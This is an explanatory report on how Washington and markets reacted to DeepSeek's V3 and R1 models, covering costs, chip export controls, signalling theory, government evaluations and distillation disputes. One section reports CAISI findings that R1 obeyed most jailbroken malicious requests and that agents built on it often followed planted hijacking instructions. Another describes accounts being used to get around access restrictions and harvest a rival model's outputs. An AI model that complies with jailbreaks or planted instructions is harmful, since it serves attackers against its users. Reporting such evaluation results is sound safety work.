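# How Washington reacted to DeepSeek's early-2025 AI models

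## The DeepSeek releases and US policy in January 2025

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. Liang Wenfeng, a co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, started it in 2023 as an offshoot of the fund. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a language model that anyone could download for free and that scored close to the best American models on tests of mathematics, science and programming. A week later, shares of Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, fell 17% in one day, and the White House, federal agencies and Congress began to respond.

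China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 was already public, having been set out in a 2017 government plan. Unlike the plan, R1 was something American engineers could run and test. Whether that difference explains how Washington behaved depends partly on timing, because several US measures of January 2025 came before the market fell, and partly on what the figures cited about DeepSeek measured.

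### V3 and R1

DeepSeek developed R1 from an earlier model, V3, which it announced on 26 December 2024. DeepSeek (2024) gave V3's size as 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a language model uses to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. Most of V3's parameters are in blocks called experts. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* reports that each expert layer has 256 of these blocks, and that each token passes through only eight of them, plus one more that handles every token. Activating fewer parameters reduces the arithmetic per token.

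That saving reduces the arithmetic a developer pays for both when training a model and when running it. V3's main training run, which set the model's parameters, covered 14.8 trillion tokens of text. By the usual rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, it took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or roughly 3 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek paid for that run once. Running the finished model, called inference, normally takes about two operations per active parameter per token, and somebody pays for them every time a user asks a question. A low training cost and a low price per answer are therefore separate claims, though people often confused them in early 2025.

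R1 has the same architecture as V3. What DeepSeek added was a further round of training that turned it into a reasoning model, one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), sets out the method. The engineers took the base version of V3 and gave it problems with answers that a program can check, such as a maths problem with a single numerical solution or a coding task with test cases. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. Each attempt earned a reward for a correct answer and for following the required format, and the algorithm then scored it against the other attempts in its group:

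advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four attempts out of sixteen earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. Each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and the training step adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The engineers supplied no worked solutions at this stage. During training, the experimental model, R1-Zero, improved its score on the 2024 AIME (an American school mathematics competition) from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer. They were also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples and alternated this reward-driven method, called reinforcement learning, with ordinary training on a wider range of writing.

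DeepSeek published the weights of both models. Anyone with enough hardware could run R1 on their own machines, alter it or build a product on it, and no one could withdraw copies that had already been downloaded. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025), in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, stress that open weights fall short of open source, because DeepSeek did not release the training data. DeepSeek's release note (2025) put R1 under the permissive MIT licence, which allows commercial use, and explicitly allowed distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek also released six smaller models distilled from R1, and claimed that R1 performed on par with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time.

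Customers who did not want to run R1 themselves could pay DeepSeek $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens to run it for them. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, about 27 times as much. For input, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) gives a price of $15 per million tokens for o1-preview, the version that preceded o1. Epoch AI attributed most of the price gap to OpenAI's large mark-up and DeepSeek's thin one, but said R1 might also be somewhat cheaper to run.

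V3 had also been cheap. Its list price from 8 February 2025 was $0.27 for input and $1.10 for output. On the day V3 was released, the software developer Simon Willison compared this price with the $3 and $15 that the American company Anthropic charged for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Willison (2024) also noted that V3 had taken about 2.8 million hours of chip time to train, compared with 30.8 million for Llama 3 405B, a Meta model that looked weaker. A month before share prices moved, it was already public that a Chinese company had trained a strong model with little computing power, and specialists were discussing it.

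### What the cost figures cover

The famous $5.576 million figure is an estimate for V3, not R1. It is the roughly 2.8 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time used in V3's final training run, multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Taboga notes that it excludes earlier research and the trial runs in which engineers test design choices. Epoch AI adds that it also excludes staff and administrative overhead. An hourly rent also doesn't show what it costs to buy and house thousands of chips, which the company or someone else must do before training can start.

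DeepSeek later put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, again assuming $2 per GPU-hour. About $202,000 of that went on R1-Zero, which used 512 H800s for about 198 hours. Another $82,000 went on R1 itself and $10,000 on creating training data. The total excludes the cost of V3, the model R1 was built on, and of preliminary experiments with a smaller model on Nvidia A100 chips. None of these figures was available in January 2025, when Epoch AI estimated that R1 had cost about $1 million on top of V3. Anyone else who put a price on R1 had to use V3's figure or guess.

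The two published numbers add up to about $5.9 million for the final training of both models. The nearest comparison is with outside estimates of computing costs for single American training runs, which Taboga takes from Stanford's AI Index. They are $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B. The gap is large even with a generous allowance for error, though the comparison is between one company's own accounting and other people's estimates. It also covers only training runs, so it is little guide to what it cost to build a company able to carry one out.

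### How chip export controls work

The H800 existed because of American export controls. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of goods, defined by their technical properties, that require a licence to be sent to restricted destinations. For the most advanced chips and Chinese buyers, the bureau reviews applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it expects to refuse but can still approve a particular case. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. Without this rule, the controls would miss much of what they target, because Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has them made in Taiwan.

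The Entity List names foreign organisations that the US government judges to be acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. Exporters need a licence to sell them controlled goods. The telecoms company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC are on the list. A listing covers only the parts of a company that it names, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). For example, Huawei sold its phone brand Honor to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. Honor never went on the list, and it resumed business with American suppliers. DeepSeek was not on the list in January 2025.

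Washington had used the Entity List against Chinese technology companies for years before it restricted AI chips as a class in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised those rules, gives their purpose as limiting exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. AI is relevant to that purpose because models trained on advanced chips can help design weapons. The Congressional Research Service describes a wider aim that includes slowing China's development of competitive capabilities in chips and AI. A good Chinese chatbot is more direct evidence of failure in the wider aim than in the narrower one.

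The 2022 rules required a licence for chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed at which chips exchange data with each other. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both limits, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800, which kept the computing speed but exchanged data more slowly. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* records that by March 2023 Nvidia was marketing the H800 as an alternative to the H100 that needed no licence. Epoch AI puts the H800's speed in one common form of data exchange at about 100 gigabytes a second, against 225 for the H100. The slower exchange is a real handicap when 2,048 chips have to train one model together, and DeepSeek put a good deal of engineering into working around it.

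In October 2023 the bureau closed the gap. According to an analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it had concluded that chips like the H800 were nearly as capable of training AI models as the restricted ones. The bureau replaced the test of connection speed with tests of total performance, performance relative to chip size, and whether the maker intended the chip for data centres. The new rule, which took effect on 17 November 2023, required a licence for the H800. Nvidia had been able to sell the chip freely in China for well under a year.

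Companies had asked the Bureau of Industry and Security for longer notice of new rules. The bureau replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. It then allowed 30 days' notice for most of the 2023 changes.

Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with another chip for China, the H20. It was an H100 with fewer computing cores and plenty of fast memory, which made it weaker for training but rather good for inference. In January 2025, American rules still allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 to Chinese customers without a licence. They had already stopped unlicensed sales of the earlier China chip used to train V3 and R1, which was less suited to running those models than the H20.

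### Measures that came before the market fell

The United States was quickly tightening export controls in the weeks before R1's release. On 2 December 2024 it restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and added 140 more organisations to the Entity List. China retaliated by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024).

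A much larger measure, the AI diffusion rule, followed on 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It extended chip licensing to most of the world, chiefly to stop Chinese companies from getting American chips through third countries. The rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners could trade freely. A second group, which included China, Russia and North Korea, faced a presumption of denial. Most other countries got a quota of computing power, with easier terms for data centres that the bureau had approved in advance.

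The rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models, those whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. Training V3 took about a thirtieth of that, and its weights were public in any case, so the new control would not have covered a similar model made by an American company.

Exporters had 120 days to comply with most of the AI diffusion rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. They never had to, because by the 15 May deadline the Trump administration had announced that it would rescind the rule and had told officials not to enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* recounts.

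Two days after the diffusion rule, the bureau announced stricter checks on chip factories to keep them from making advanced chips for Chinese customers who hide behind intermediaries. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) gives 16 January as the day this rule took effect and 31 January as the day companies had to start complying. Because the compliance date fell four days after the crash in Nvidia's shares, readers could easily mistake the rule for a decision made after the crash.

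Also on 16 January, the bureau added 16 organisations in China and Singapore to the Entity List and, in a separate rule, 11 more in China. The second group included Zhipu, a Chinese developer of language models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted rule on addition of entities*. Washington had therefore placed one of its stronger trade restrictions on a domestic rival of DeepSeek four days before R1 came out.

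Donald Trump took office on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1, and revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI within hours. That order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. On 21 January Trump stood beside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank as they announced Stargate, a private venture that planned to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. On 23 January he signed an order directing officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an AI action plan within 180 days.

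R1 was already public when the last two of these events happened, so the timing alone does not rule out a connection, but the rest of the evidence nearly does. Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order, and the order of 23 January carried that repeal through. A venture the size of Stargate takes far longer than a day to arrange. Some commentators suspected instead that DeepSeek had timed its release to spoil the inauguration or Stargate. Mercer and colleagues mention this idea, but also the possibility that Chinese companies were hurrying to publish before the new year holiday. The holiday explanation fits better with the other Chinese models that appeared in the same fortnight.

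| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2024 | The Commerce Department restricts high-bandwidth memory and lists 140 more organisations |
| 26 December | DeepSeek releases V3 |
| 13 January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI diffusion rule |
| 15–16 January | The Commerce Department tightens checks on chip factories and puts Zhipu on the Entity List |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1; Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, reports similar mathematics scores for its model Kimi k1.5; Trump takes office and revokes Biden's AI order |
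| 21 January | OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announce Stargate at the White House |
| 22 January | ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, releases Doubao-1.5-pro |
| 23 January | Trump signs a new executive order on AI |
| 25 January | Researchers in Hong Kong reproduce part of R1's training method on a much smaller model |
| 27 January | Nvidia's shares fall by 17% |
| 29 January | OpenAI suggests that DeepSeek may have distilled its models |
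| 31 January | Companies must start to comply with the chip-factory rule; OpenAI releases a new reasoning model, o3-mini |

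## What a model release can prove that a statement cannot

Economists and political scientists have a well-developed theory of why people should treat a model that anyone can test very differently, as evidence, from a stated ambition such as China's 2017 AI plan. They worked out much of the theory for military crises, in which every government wants to look strong and its rivals know it.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and indices

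A statement is cheap talk if it is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. A government on course to lead the world in AI and one that only hopes to lead can publish the same plan. Even if the plan is sincere, a reader can't tell from the text which of the two governments wrote it.

A costly signal is an action that informs others because a bluffer would find it too expensive to copy. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes, works through an example. A challenger must decide whether to escalate a dispute with a defender, who doesn't know whether the challenger is strong or weak. Victory is worth 10 to either sort of challenger, and leaving things alone is worth 0. Escalating means mobilising troops and disrupting the economy, which costs a strong challenger 5 and a weak one 11. If the defender gives way, the payoffs are:

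strong challenger: 10 − 5 = 5

weak challenger: 10 − 11 = −1

The weak challenger would end up worse off even if it won, so it never escalates. A defender who sees escalation can therefore be sure that the challenger is strong.

That certainty depends on the size of the gap. Suppose escalating lowers the weak challenger's payoff by 7. It now gains 3 if the defender gives way. If the defender resists, the challenger has to back down and loses another 10, for a total loss of 17. Bluffing is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of resistance is below 3 in 20. In the outcome Slantchev derives, the weak challenger bluffs some of the time and the defender resists some of the time. A defender who initially sees a 20% chance of facing a strong challenger should expect a weak one to bluff about 6% of the time. Seeing escalation then raises the defender's estimate to 80%, which still leaves real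 doubt.

A signal that costs its sender little may persuade nobody. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) tested four ways of making a signal costly in controlled experiments. With three of them, people found a low-cost signal no more credible than a free one, and credibility jumped only when the cost was high. The exception was a cost that the sender pays in advance and can recover by keeping its word.

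Slantchev's limiting case is an action that a weak actor could not perform at all. In Slantchev's telling, Israeli aircraft dropped paint on Egypt's Aswan Dam during the Yom Kippur War of 1973. An air force unable to destroy the dam could not have done this, so the paint proved that Israel could flood the Nile valley. Slantchev tells the story in a footnote without a source, but the logic holds even if the history is wrong. The paint would be a revealed capability, an ability shown by doing something that an actor without the ability could not do. This differs from a costly signal, which a bluffer could copy but would not want to.

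The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a related distinction in 1970. Snyder's profile of his work, *Robert Jervis*, describes it as one between signals, which an actor can send "on the cheap", and indices, which are too costly or too integral to the actor's make-up to fake. Scholars now usually call the pair cheap talk and costly signals, Snyder adds. The newer names obscure a useful point, which is that an index, unlike a signal, need not have a sender. A listener can locate a submarine by its engine noise even though the crew doesn't want to be found. In this sense, R1's answers to new maths problems are an index of what DeepSeek had built, whatever DeepSeek wanted people to conclude from them.

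### Why anyone would reveal a capability

Slantchev thinks demonstrations like the one at Aswan are rare, because an opponent who has seen an ability can prepare for it. That was the usual view of secret military capabilities until Green and Long (2020) qualified it in *Conceal or Reveal?*. They argue that in a long peacetime rivalry, a state may gain more politically from showing a secret capability than it loses militarily. A state is more likely to show a capability if others could duplicate it, or if the rival is unlikely to find a countermeasure. Based on the same considerations, an article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, advises hiding a unique and irreplaceable capability if the enemy could counter it cheaply.

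Hiding a weapon is also risky. Mahnken points out in *Selective Disclosure* that a rival that doesn't know about a secret weapon will misjudge the military balance, perhaps badly enough to start a war it expects to win. Mahnken's cases include the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft.

The theory only partly applies, because DeepSeek is a company and R1 is a commercial product. It does help explain why DeepSeek gave up less by publishing R1 than it seemed to. OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models were possible, and Moonshot AI reported similar mathematics scores the day R1 came out, so DeepSeek was not giving away anything unique. Washington's obvious countermeasure was to tighten chip controls, and it was already doing that.

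DeepSeek gave its audience the models themselves, so outsiders could test them thoroughly and American companies could learn from them. The dam case differs in this respect, because Egypt would have learned what Israeli bombers could do without acquiring any bombers.

### How far belief should move

Bayes' rule gives a way to compare a statement with a release. It uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

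odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose, for illustration, that an American official thinks there is a 20% chance that a Chinese lab is near the frontier, meaning its models are close to the best in the world. The odds are then 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25.

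Suppose the lab announces that it is near the frontier. If near-frontier labs make such announcements 1.1 times as often as other labs, the odds that it is near the frontier rise from 0.25 to 0.275, and the probability rises from 20% to about 22%. The official has learned almost nothing. Suppose the lab instead publishes a model that appears to match the best American ones. If 90% of near-frontier labs could do this and 10% of other labs could, the ratio is 9. The odds then rise from 0.25 to 2.25, and the probability rises from 20% to about 69%.

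It would take about 23 independent statements to shift belief as much as that one release. Officials who repeat the same government's line are not independent, so in practice perhaps no number of speeches would be enough.

The starting estimate also matters. An engineer who had tried V3 in December 2024 might have put the probability at 60% before R1 appeared. The release would then raise that estimate to 93%, a smaller increase than the official's. Many people in the American industry seem to have started closer to the official's estimate than to the engineer's. In *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek's Sputnik Moment* (Goodrich, 2025), an interview three weeks after the release, the technology analyst Jimmy Goodrich said that American companies had believed they were two years ahead of Chinese rivals, and that the true lead now looked more like three to six months.

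The ratio is only 9, while the paint on the dam would be close to conclusive, because a lab that is well behind can make a model look better than it is. It can train on the questions in well-known tests, train on a stronger model's answers, or choose which results to publish. How much R1 proved therefore depends on which of these possibilities outsiders could rule out, and they could do this far better for some of the claims that came with the model than for others.

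### What outsiders could check about R1

DeepSeek's claims about R1's performance were the easiest to test. Anyone with the hardware could write problems that had never been on the internet, run the published weights on them and mark the answers. Testers could also be sure they were all examining the same model, which is harder when a company hosts the model itself and can change it overnight. People had little need to take DeepSeek's word for R1's performance, because thousands of them could have noticed if the company had invented its published scores.

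Outsiders could check the cost of running R1 nearly as easily. Taboga points out that once the weights were public, the price of serving the model could not stay far above the cost of renting the chips to run it, whatever DeepSeek charged. A rival hosting company could work out for itself whether DeepSeek's low price was realistic.

DeepSeek's training cost of about $5.6 million was a company's claim, which outsiders could only partly check for consistency. The weights show the model's size and how many parameters it uses for each token, but not how many tokens DeepSeek trained on or how many failed runs came first. Goodrich cites outside estimates nearer $100 million, which include engineering and other accumulated costs. Taboga notes that later analysts also doubted DeepSeek's account of its efficiency. Outsiders therefore had good reason to believe that the training run was cheap by American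 standards, but could not confirm the figure that made headlines.

DeepSeek's claim that it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s was even weaker. A finished model does not reliably show which chips trained it. DeepSeek could name the H800 without admitting to anything illegal, and a company that had used smuggled chips would have had every reason to name the same one. The claim may well be true, and DeepSeek's effort to work around the H800's slow connections supports it, but the statement itself gave doubters in Washington little reason to change their minds.

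### What government testers found

The main official test of DeepSeek's performance came eight months after R1, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models were R1, its May 2025 update and the newer V3.1. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

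CAISI used 19 benchmarks, including private tests that DeepSeek could not have trained on. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* adds that the testers ran downloaded weights instead of using DeepSeek's online service. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, by the widest margin in software engineering and cybersecurity, where it solved over 20% more tasks. One American model did about as well as V3.1 on the 13 performance benchmarks and cost 35% less on average, so DeepSeek no longer had a price advantage over that model.

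The security results were much more lopsided. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get round a model's refusals, the updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. These results matter to anyone who downloads the model, though DeepSeek's own website may have filters that the weights lack.

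Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the evaluation showed "DeepSeek trailing far behind". That is more than the performance results support. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so comparing it with R1 and V3.1 does not show how R1 compared with o1 in January. Lutnick's department also runs the export controls and had an obvious interest in the result. In the same evaluation, NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January, which suggests the models had something to offer.

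CAISI's next DeepSeek evaluation is better evidence on the size of the gap. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks that it had committed to in advance. It combined the results with a statistical model from school examinations, in which the probability that a model solves a question depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

probability of success = σ(ability − difficulty)

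Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting this formula to many models and questions puts every model on one scale. CAISI set the scale so that a 200-point difference means a threefold difference in the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task were therefore about a third of Opus 4.6's and a twelfth of GPT-5.5's. CAISI judged V4 Pro roughly level with GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

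DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months. The CAISI test scores below show where most of the disagreement came from.

| Benchmark | Available to developers? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
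| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | No | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |

V4 Pro was close behind the American models, or ahead of one of them, on tests that any developer could see in advance, but far behind on the two held-out tests. CAISI reran GPQA-Diamond and got the result DeepSeek had reported. The flattering impression came from DeepSeek's choice of which benchmarks to report, not from made-up numbers. This is a good reason not to treat a release as conclusive evidence until outsiders have tested the model on their own questions.

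CAISI also found V4 Pro cheaper to use than the nearest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The eight-month estimate is easier to trust because CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, published a result so unhelpful to the position the department took the previous September.

A test of another Chinese model shows how much open weights help testers. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how British and American government testers examined a Moonshot AI model in July 2026, before its weights were public. Because of the way the model was hosted, they could run only some of their tests. Their overall estimate of its hacking ability was based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and had a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. They still found that Kimi K3 never took full control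 of a target on that benchmark, while the best American models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

Other estimates of the Chinese lag are lower than CAISI's. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna mentioned a possible three to six months and complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its results on Chinese propaganda in model answers (Khanna, 2026). Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap on LiveBench, a public set of tests, at 3% in October 2026, down from 15% early in the year, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026). The gap probably narrowed after CAISI's test in April, since Lea was scoring a newer DeepSeek model. But a 3% difference in score is hard to translate into months, because the gap between two models depends on the test. V4 Pro was six points behind GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond and 34 points behind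 on PortBench.

### Whether R1's abilities were DeepSeek's own

Testing can show what a model does, but not how its developer trained it to do it. Nine days after R1's release, OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek might have distilled OpenAI's models. The accusation raised doubts about how good DeepSeek was and whether it could keep up if American firms cut off its access to their models. It didn't raise doubts about R1's performance, because a model that learned from copied answers can still solve the problems it is given.

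Distillation also makes a release weaker evidence, because it gives a lab that is behind a cheaper way to appear caught up, much as lowering the weak challenger's costs from 11 to 7 makes bluffing worthwhile. Suppose it raises the chance that such a lab could produce an R1 from 10% to 30%. The likelihood ratio then falls from 9 to 3, and the official who started at 20% ends at 43% instead of 69%.

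DeepSeek answered in material that accompanied its journal paper on R1. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the response. DeepSeek said it had trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and had not deliberately added synthetic data, meaning text written by other models. It conceded that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. This denial covers only the base model, but copied reasoning would help most in the later stages of training.

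The best evidence in DeepSeek's favour is its training method. R1-Zero improved through rewards for correct answers, with no worked solutions to imitate, and the researchers in Hong Kong were able to reproduce part of that method. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from its users, so DeepSeek could not have collected it through the normal service. None of this rules out copying at some stage, but it makes it hard to believe that R1 was just a copy of o1.

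More detailed accusations came in February 2026. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. On 23 February, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

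Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, less than 1% of the total, compared with 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Some of the prompts attributed to DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which is what a developer would want for training a reasoning model. Others had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that its grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Others asked it to rewrite politically sensitive questions in forms that would be safe under Chinese censorship. Anthropic said it had matched internet addresses, payment methods and account data, and traced the accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers.

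Anthropic published these totals without the underlying logs, so outsiders must rely on its account. It competes with the companies it accused, and it used the accusation to defend export controls, which it has long supported. It argued that if Chinese progress depends on copying, that progress doesn't show that the controls have failed. Still, making such a specific false charge against named rivals would be risky, and OpenAI had independently made a similar one. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in *Fortune*, described the episode as part of a long debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. The Chinese report on Lea's figures called the distillation charges groundless.

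Timing is the main difficulty for R1 in particular. Anthropic gave no dates for DeepSeek's activity and made its announcement thirteen months after R1's release, so the exchanges may have helped only later DeepSeek models. The same caution applies to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which concluded in a joint report with the Select Committee that November that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. That judgement covers Chinese AI as a whole after nearly two more years of development. R1's independence remains disputed, so anyone using the release to judge the skill of DeepSeek's engineers in January 2025 should have discounted it somewhat.

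### Whether the release was a message from Beijing

In Slantchev's game, the challenger escalates because it wants the defender to see. Some American observers read R1's release in the same way, partly because of its date. In CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, the analyst Gregory Allen pointed out that DeepSeek released the model on the day of Trump's second inauguration. Shortly before the Lunar New Year, three other Chinese labs had also announced models that they said could match o1. Allen's colleague Yasir Atalan wrote in CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* that the Chinese government had probably orchestrated the simultaneous releases.

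The CSIS commentary's only evidence that the government orchestrated the releases is that they came close together. But Chinese companies had an ordinary reason to publish before the holiday, so the releases were about as likely to cluster without government direction as with it. Their timing should therefore barely change how likely we think orchestration is.

In an interview, Goodrich described DeepSeek as an outlier with no strong ties to the government, and as evidence that good work in China can come "where the government least expects it". Goodrich thought the 20 January release date may have been a coincidence. Other Chinese achievements from those weeks raise similar questions about timing. China announced a record 1,000-second run of its fusion reactor on 20 January, and it test-flew a new fighter jet on 26 December, the day DeepSeek released V3. When a country makes this many announcements,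 plenty of the dates will look significant by chance.

Goodrich also reports that on 20 January Liang Wenfeng attended a meeting of the State Council, China's cabinet, with Premier Li Qiang. At least one senior official had evidently heard of DeepSeek before Americans panicked about it, which undercuts the idea that the company was too minor for the government to notice. But an invitation to a meeting is weak evidence that the government ordered DeepSeek to publish a model.

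The state's role after the release is much clearer. Goodrich describes state media and nationalist commentators using R1 to argue that sanctions could not hold China back, which Beijing hoped would deter further export controls. By November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee was calling the distribution of open-weight models a deliberate Chinese strategy, and it quoted a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". China could have such a strategy without any official having decided when DeepSeek published R1. Most likely, DeepSeek, a private company, released the model for its own reasons and the government then used it as evidence against sanctions.

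Who chose R1's release date has no bearing on what DeepSeek could do. The model solved the same problems on an American engineer's computer whether Liang picked the date, an official did or nobody thought about it. An index is evidence because of what it takes to produce it, whether or not anyone meant it as a message. But whether a government staged the release does affect what a reader should assume about abilities that weren't shown. A government staging a display chooses what to reveal, and Mahnken describes states disclosing capabilities selectively to confuse a rival or provoke it into wasting money. If Beijing had stage-managed R1, Washington would have had more reason to wonder what China was keeping back.

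Knowing what a rival can do also leaves open what it will do. Paint on the Aswan Dam would have proved that Israel could drown millions of people, but would have revealed very little about whether it was willing to. R1 proved that a Chinese company could build a strong reasoning model. It did not show whether China's armed forces would use such models, or whether DeepSeek would go on publishing its weights. To judge those intentions, Washington still had to rely largely on statements, past behaviour and guesswork. The guesswork is made worse by a habit described in Snyder's profile of Jervis. People tend to overestimate how far their opponents intend the harm they cause, and officials who had just watched Nvidia's shares fall by 17% were poorly placed to resist that tendency.

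## Why markets fell a week after the release

Most of what alarmed investors on 27 January 2025 had been public since late December 2024, including V3's low training cost and the type of chip DeepSeek had used. Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on AI at OpenAI and Tesla, praised DeepSeek for training V3 on a "joke of a budget" (Fortune, 2025). In early January, Tony (2025) asked in *Inside DeepSeek-V3*, an issue of a newsletter on Chinese AI, whether American export controls were falling short.

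R1 didn't move prices at first either. American stock markets were closed for a public holiday on 20 January, the day it was released, but open for the rest of the week. On Wednesday 22 January, AI shares rallied sharply on the Stargate announcement, according to *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025). R1 had been free to download for two days by then, but investors didn't dump those shares until the following Monday.

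The first fall came on Friday 24 January, when Nvidia closed about 3% down at $142.62. In *NVIDIA stock slides as AI-related capex faces questions post China’s DeepSeek launch*, Thapliyal (2025) linked this to new doubts about AI spending. *Nvidia shares spooked as China’s DeepSeek raises questions over AI capex* (2025) notes that Nvidia still ended the week of R1's release higher than it began. The following Monday, Nvidia closed at $118.42.

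### How the news reached investors

Between the Wednesday rally and the Monday crash, DeepSeek's phone app became a hit. Appfigures' *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT* (2025) estimated on 24 January that it had passed a million downloads. Economy Middle East reports that the app climbed from 31st to first in Apple's US store in about two days, reaching the top on Sunday 26 January, and had 2.6 million downloads by Monday morning.

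DeepSeek's app had been available since 10 January and ran on V3, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025). Its place in the charts showed that many people wanted to try it, but gave little evidence of what the model cost to train or how many chips the world would need.

Meanwhile, Jeffrey Emanuel, a blogger in Brooklyn, published a 12,000-word case for betting against shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, citing DeepSeek as one of several reasons. According to Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*, which summarises a MarketWatch story, 35 people read it the day after it appeared. Then investors with millions of followers shared it. On Sunday the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 a "Sputnik moment" for AI, referring to the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

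Much of this happened over a weekend, when the New York exchanges were closed. Investors who decided on Saturday to sell Nvidia shares all had to wait until Monday, which helps explain why so much of the fall came in one session.

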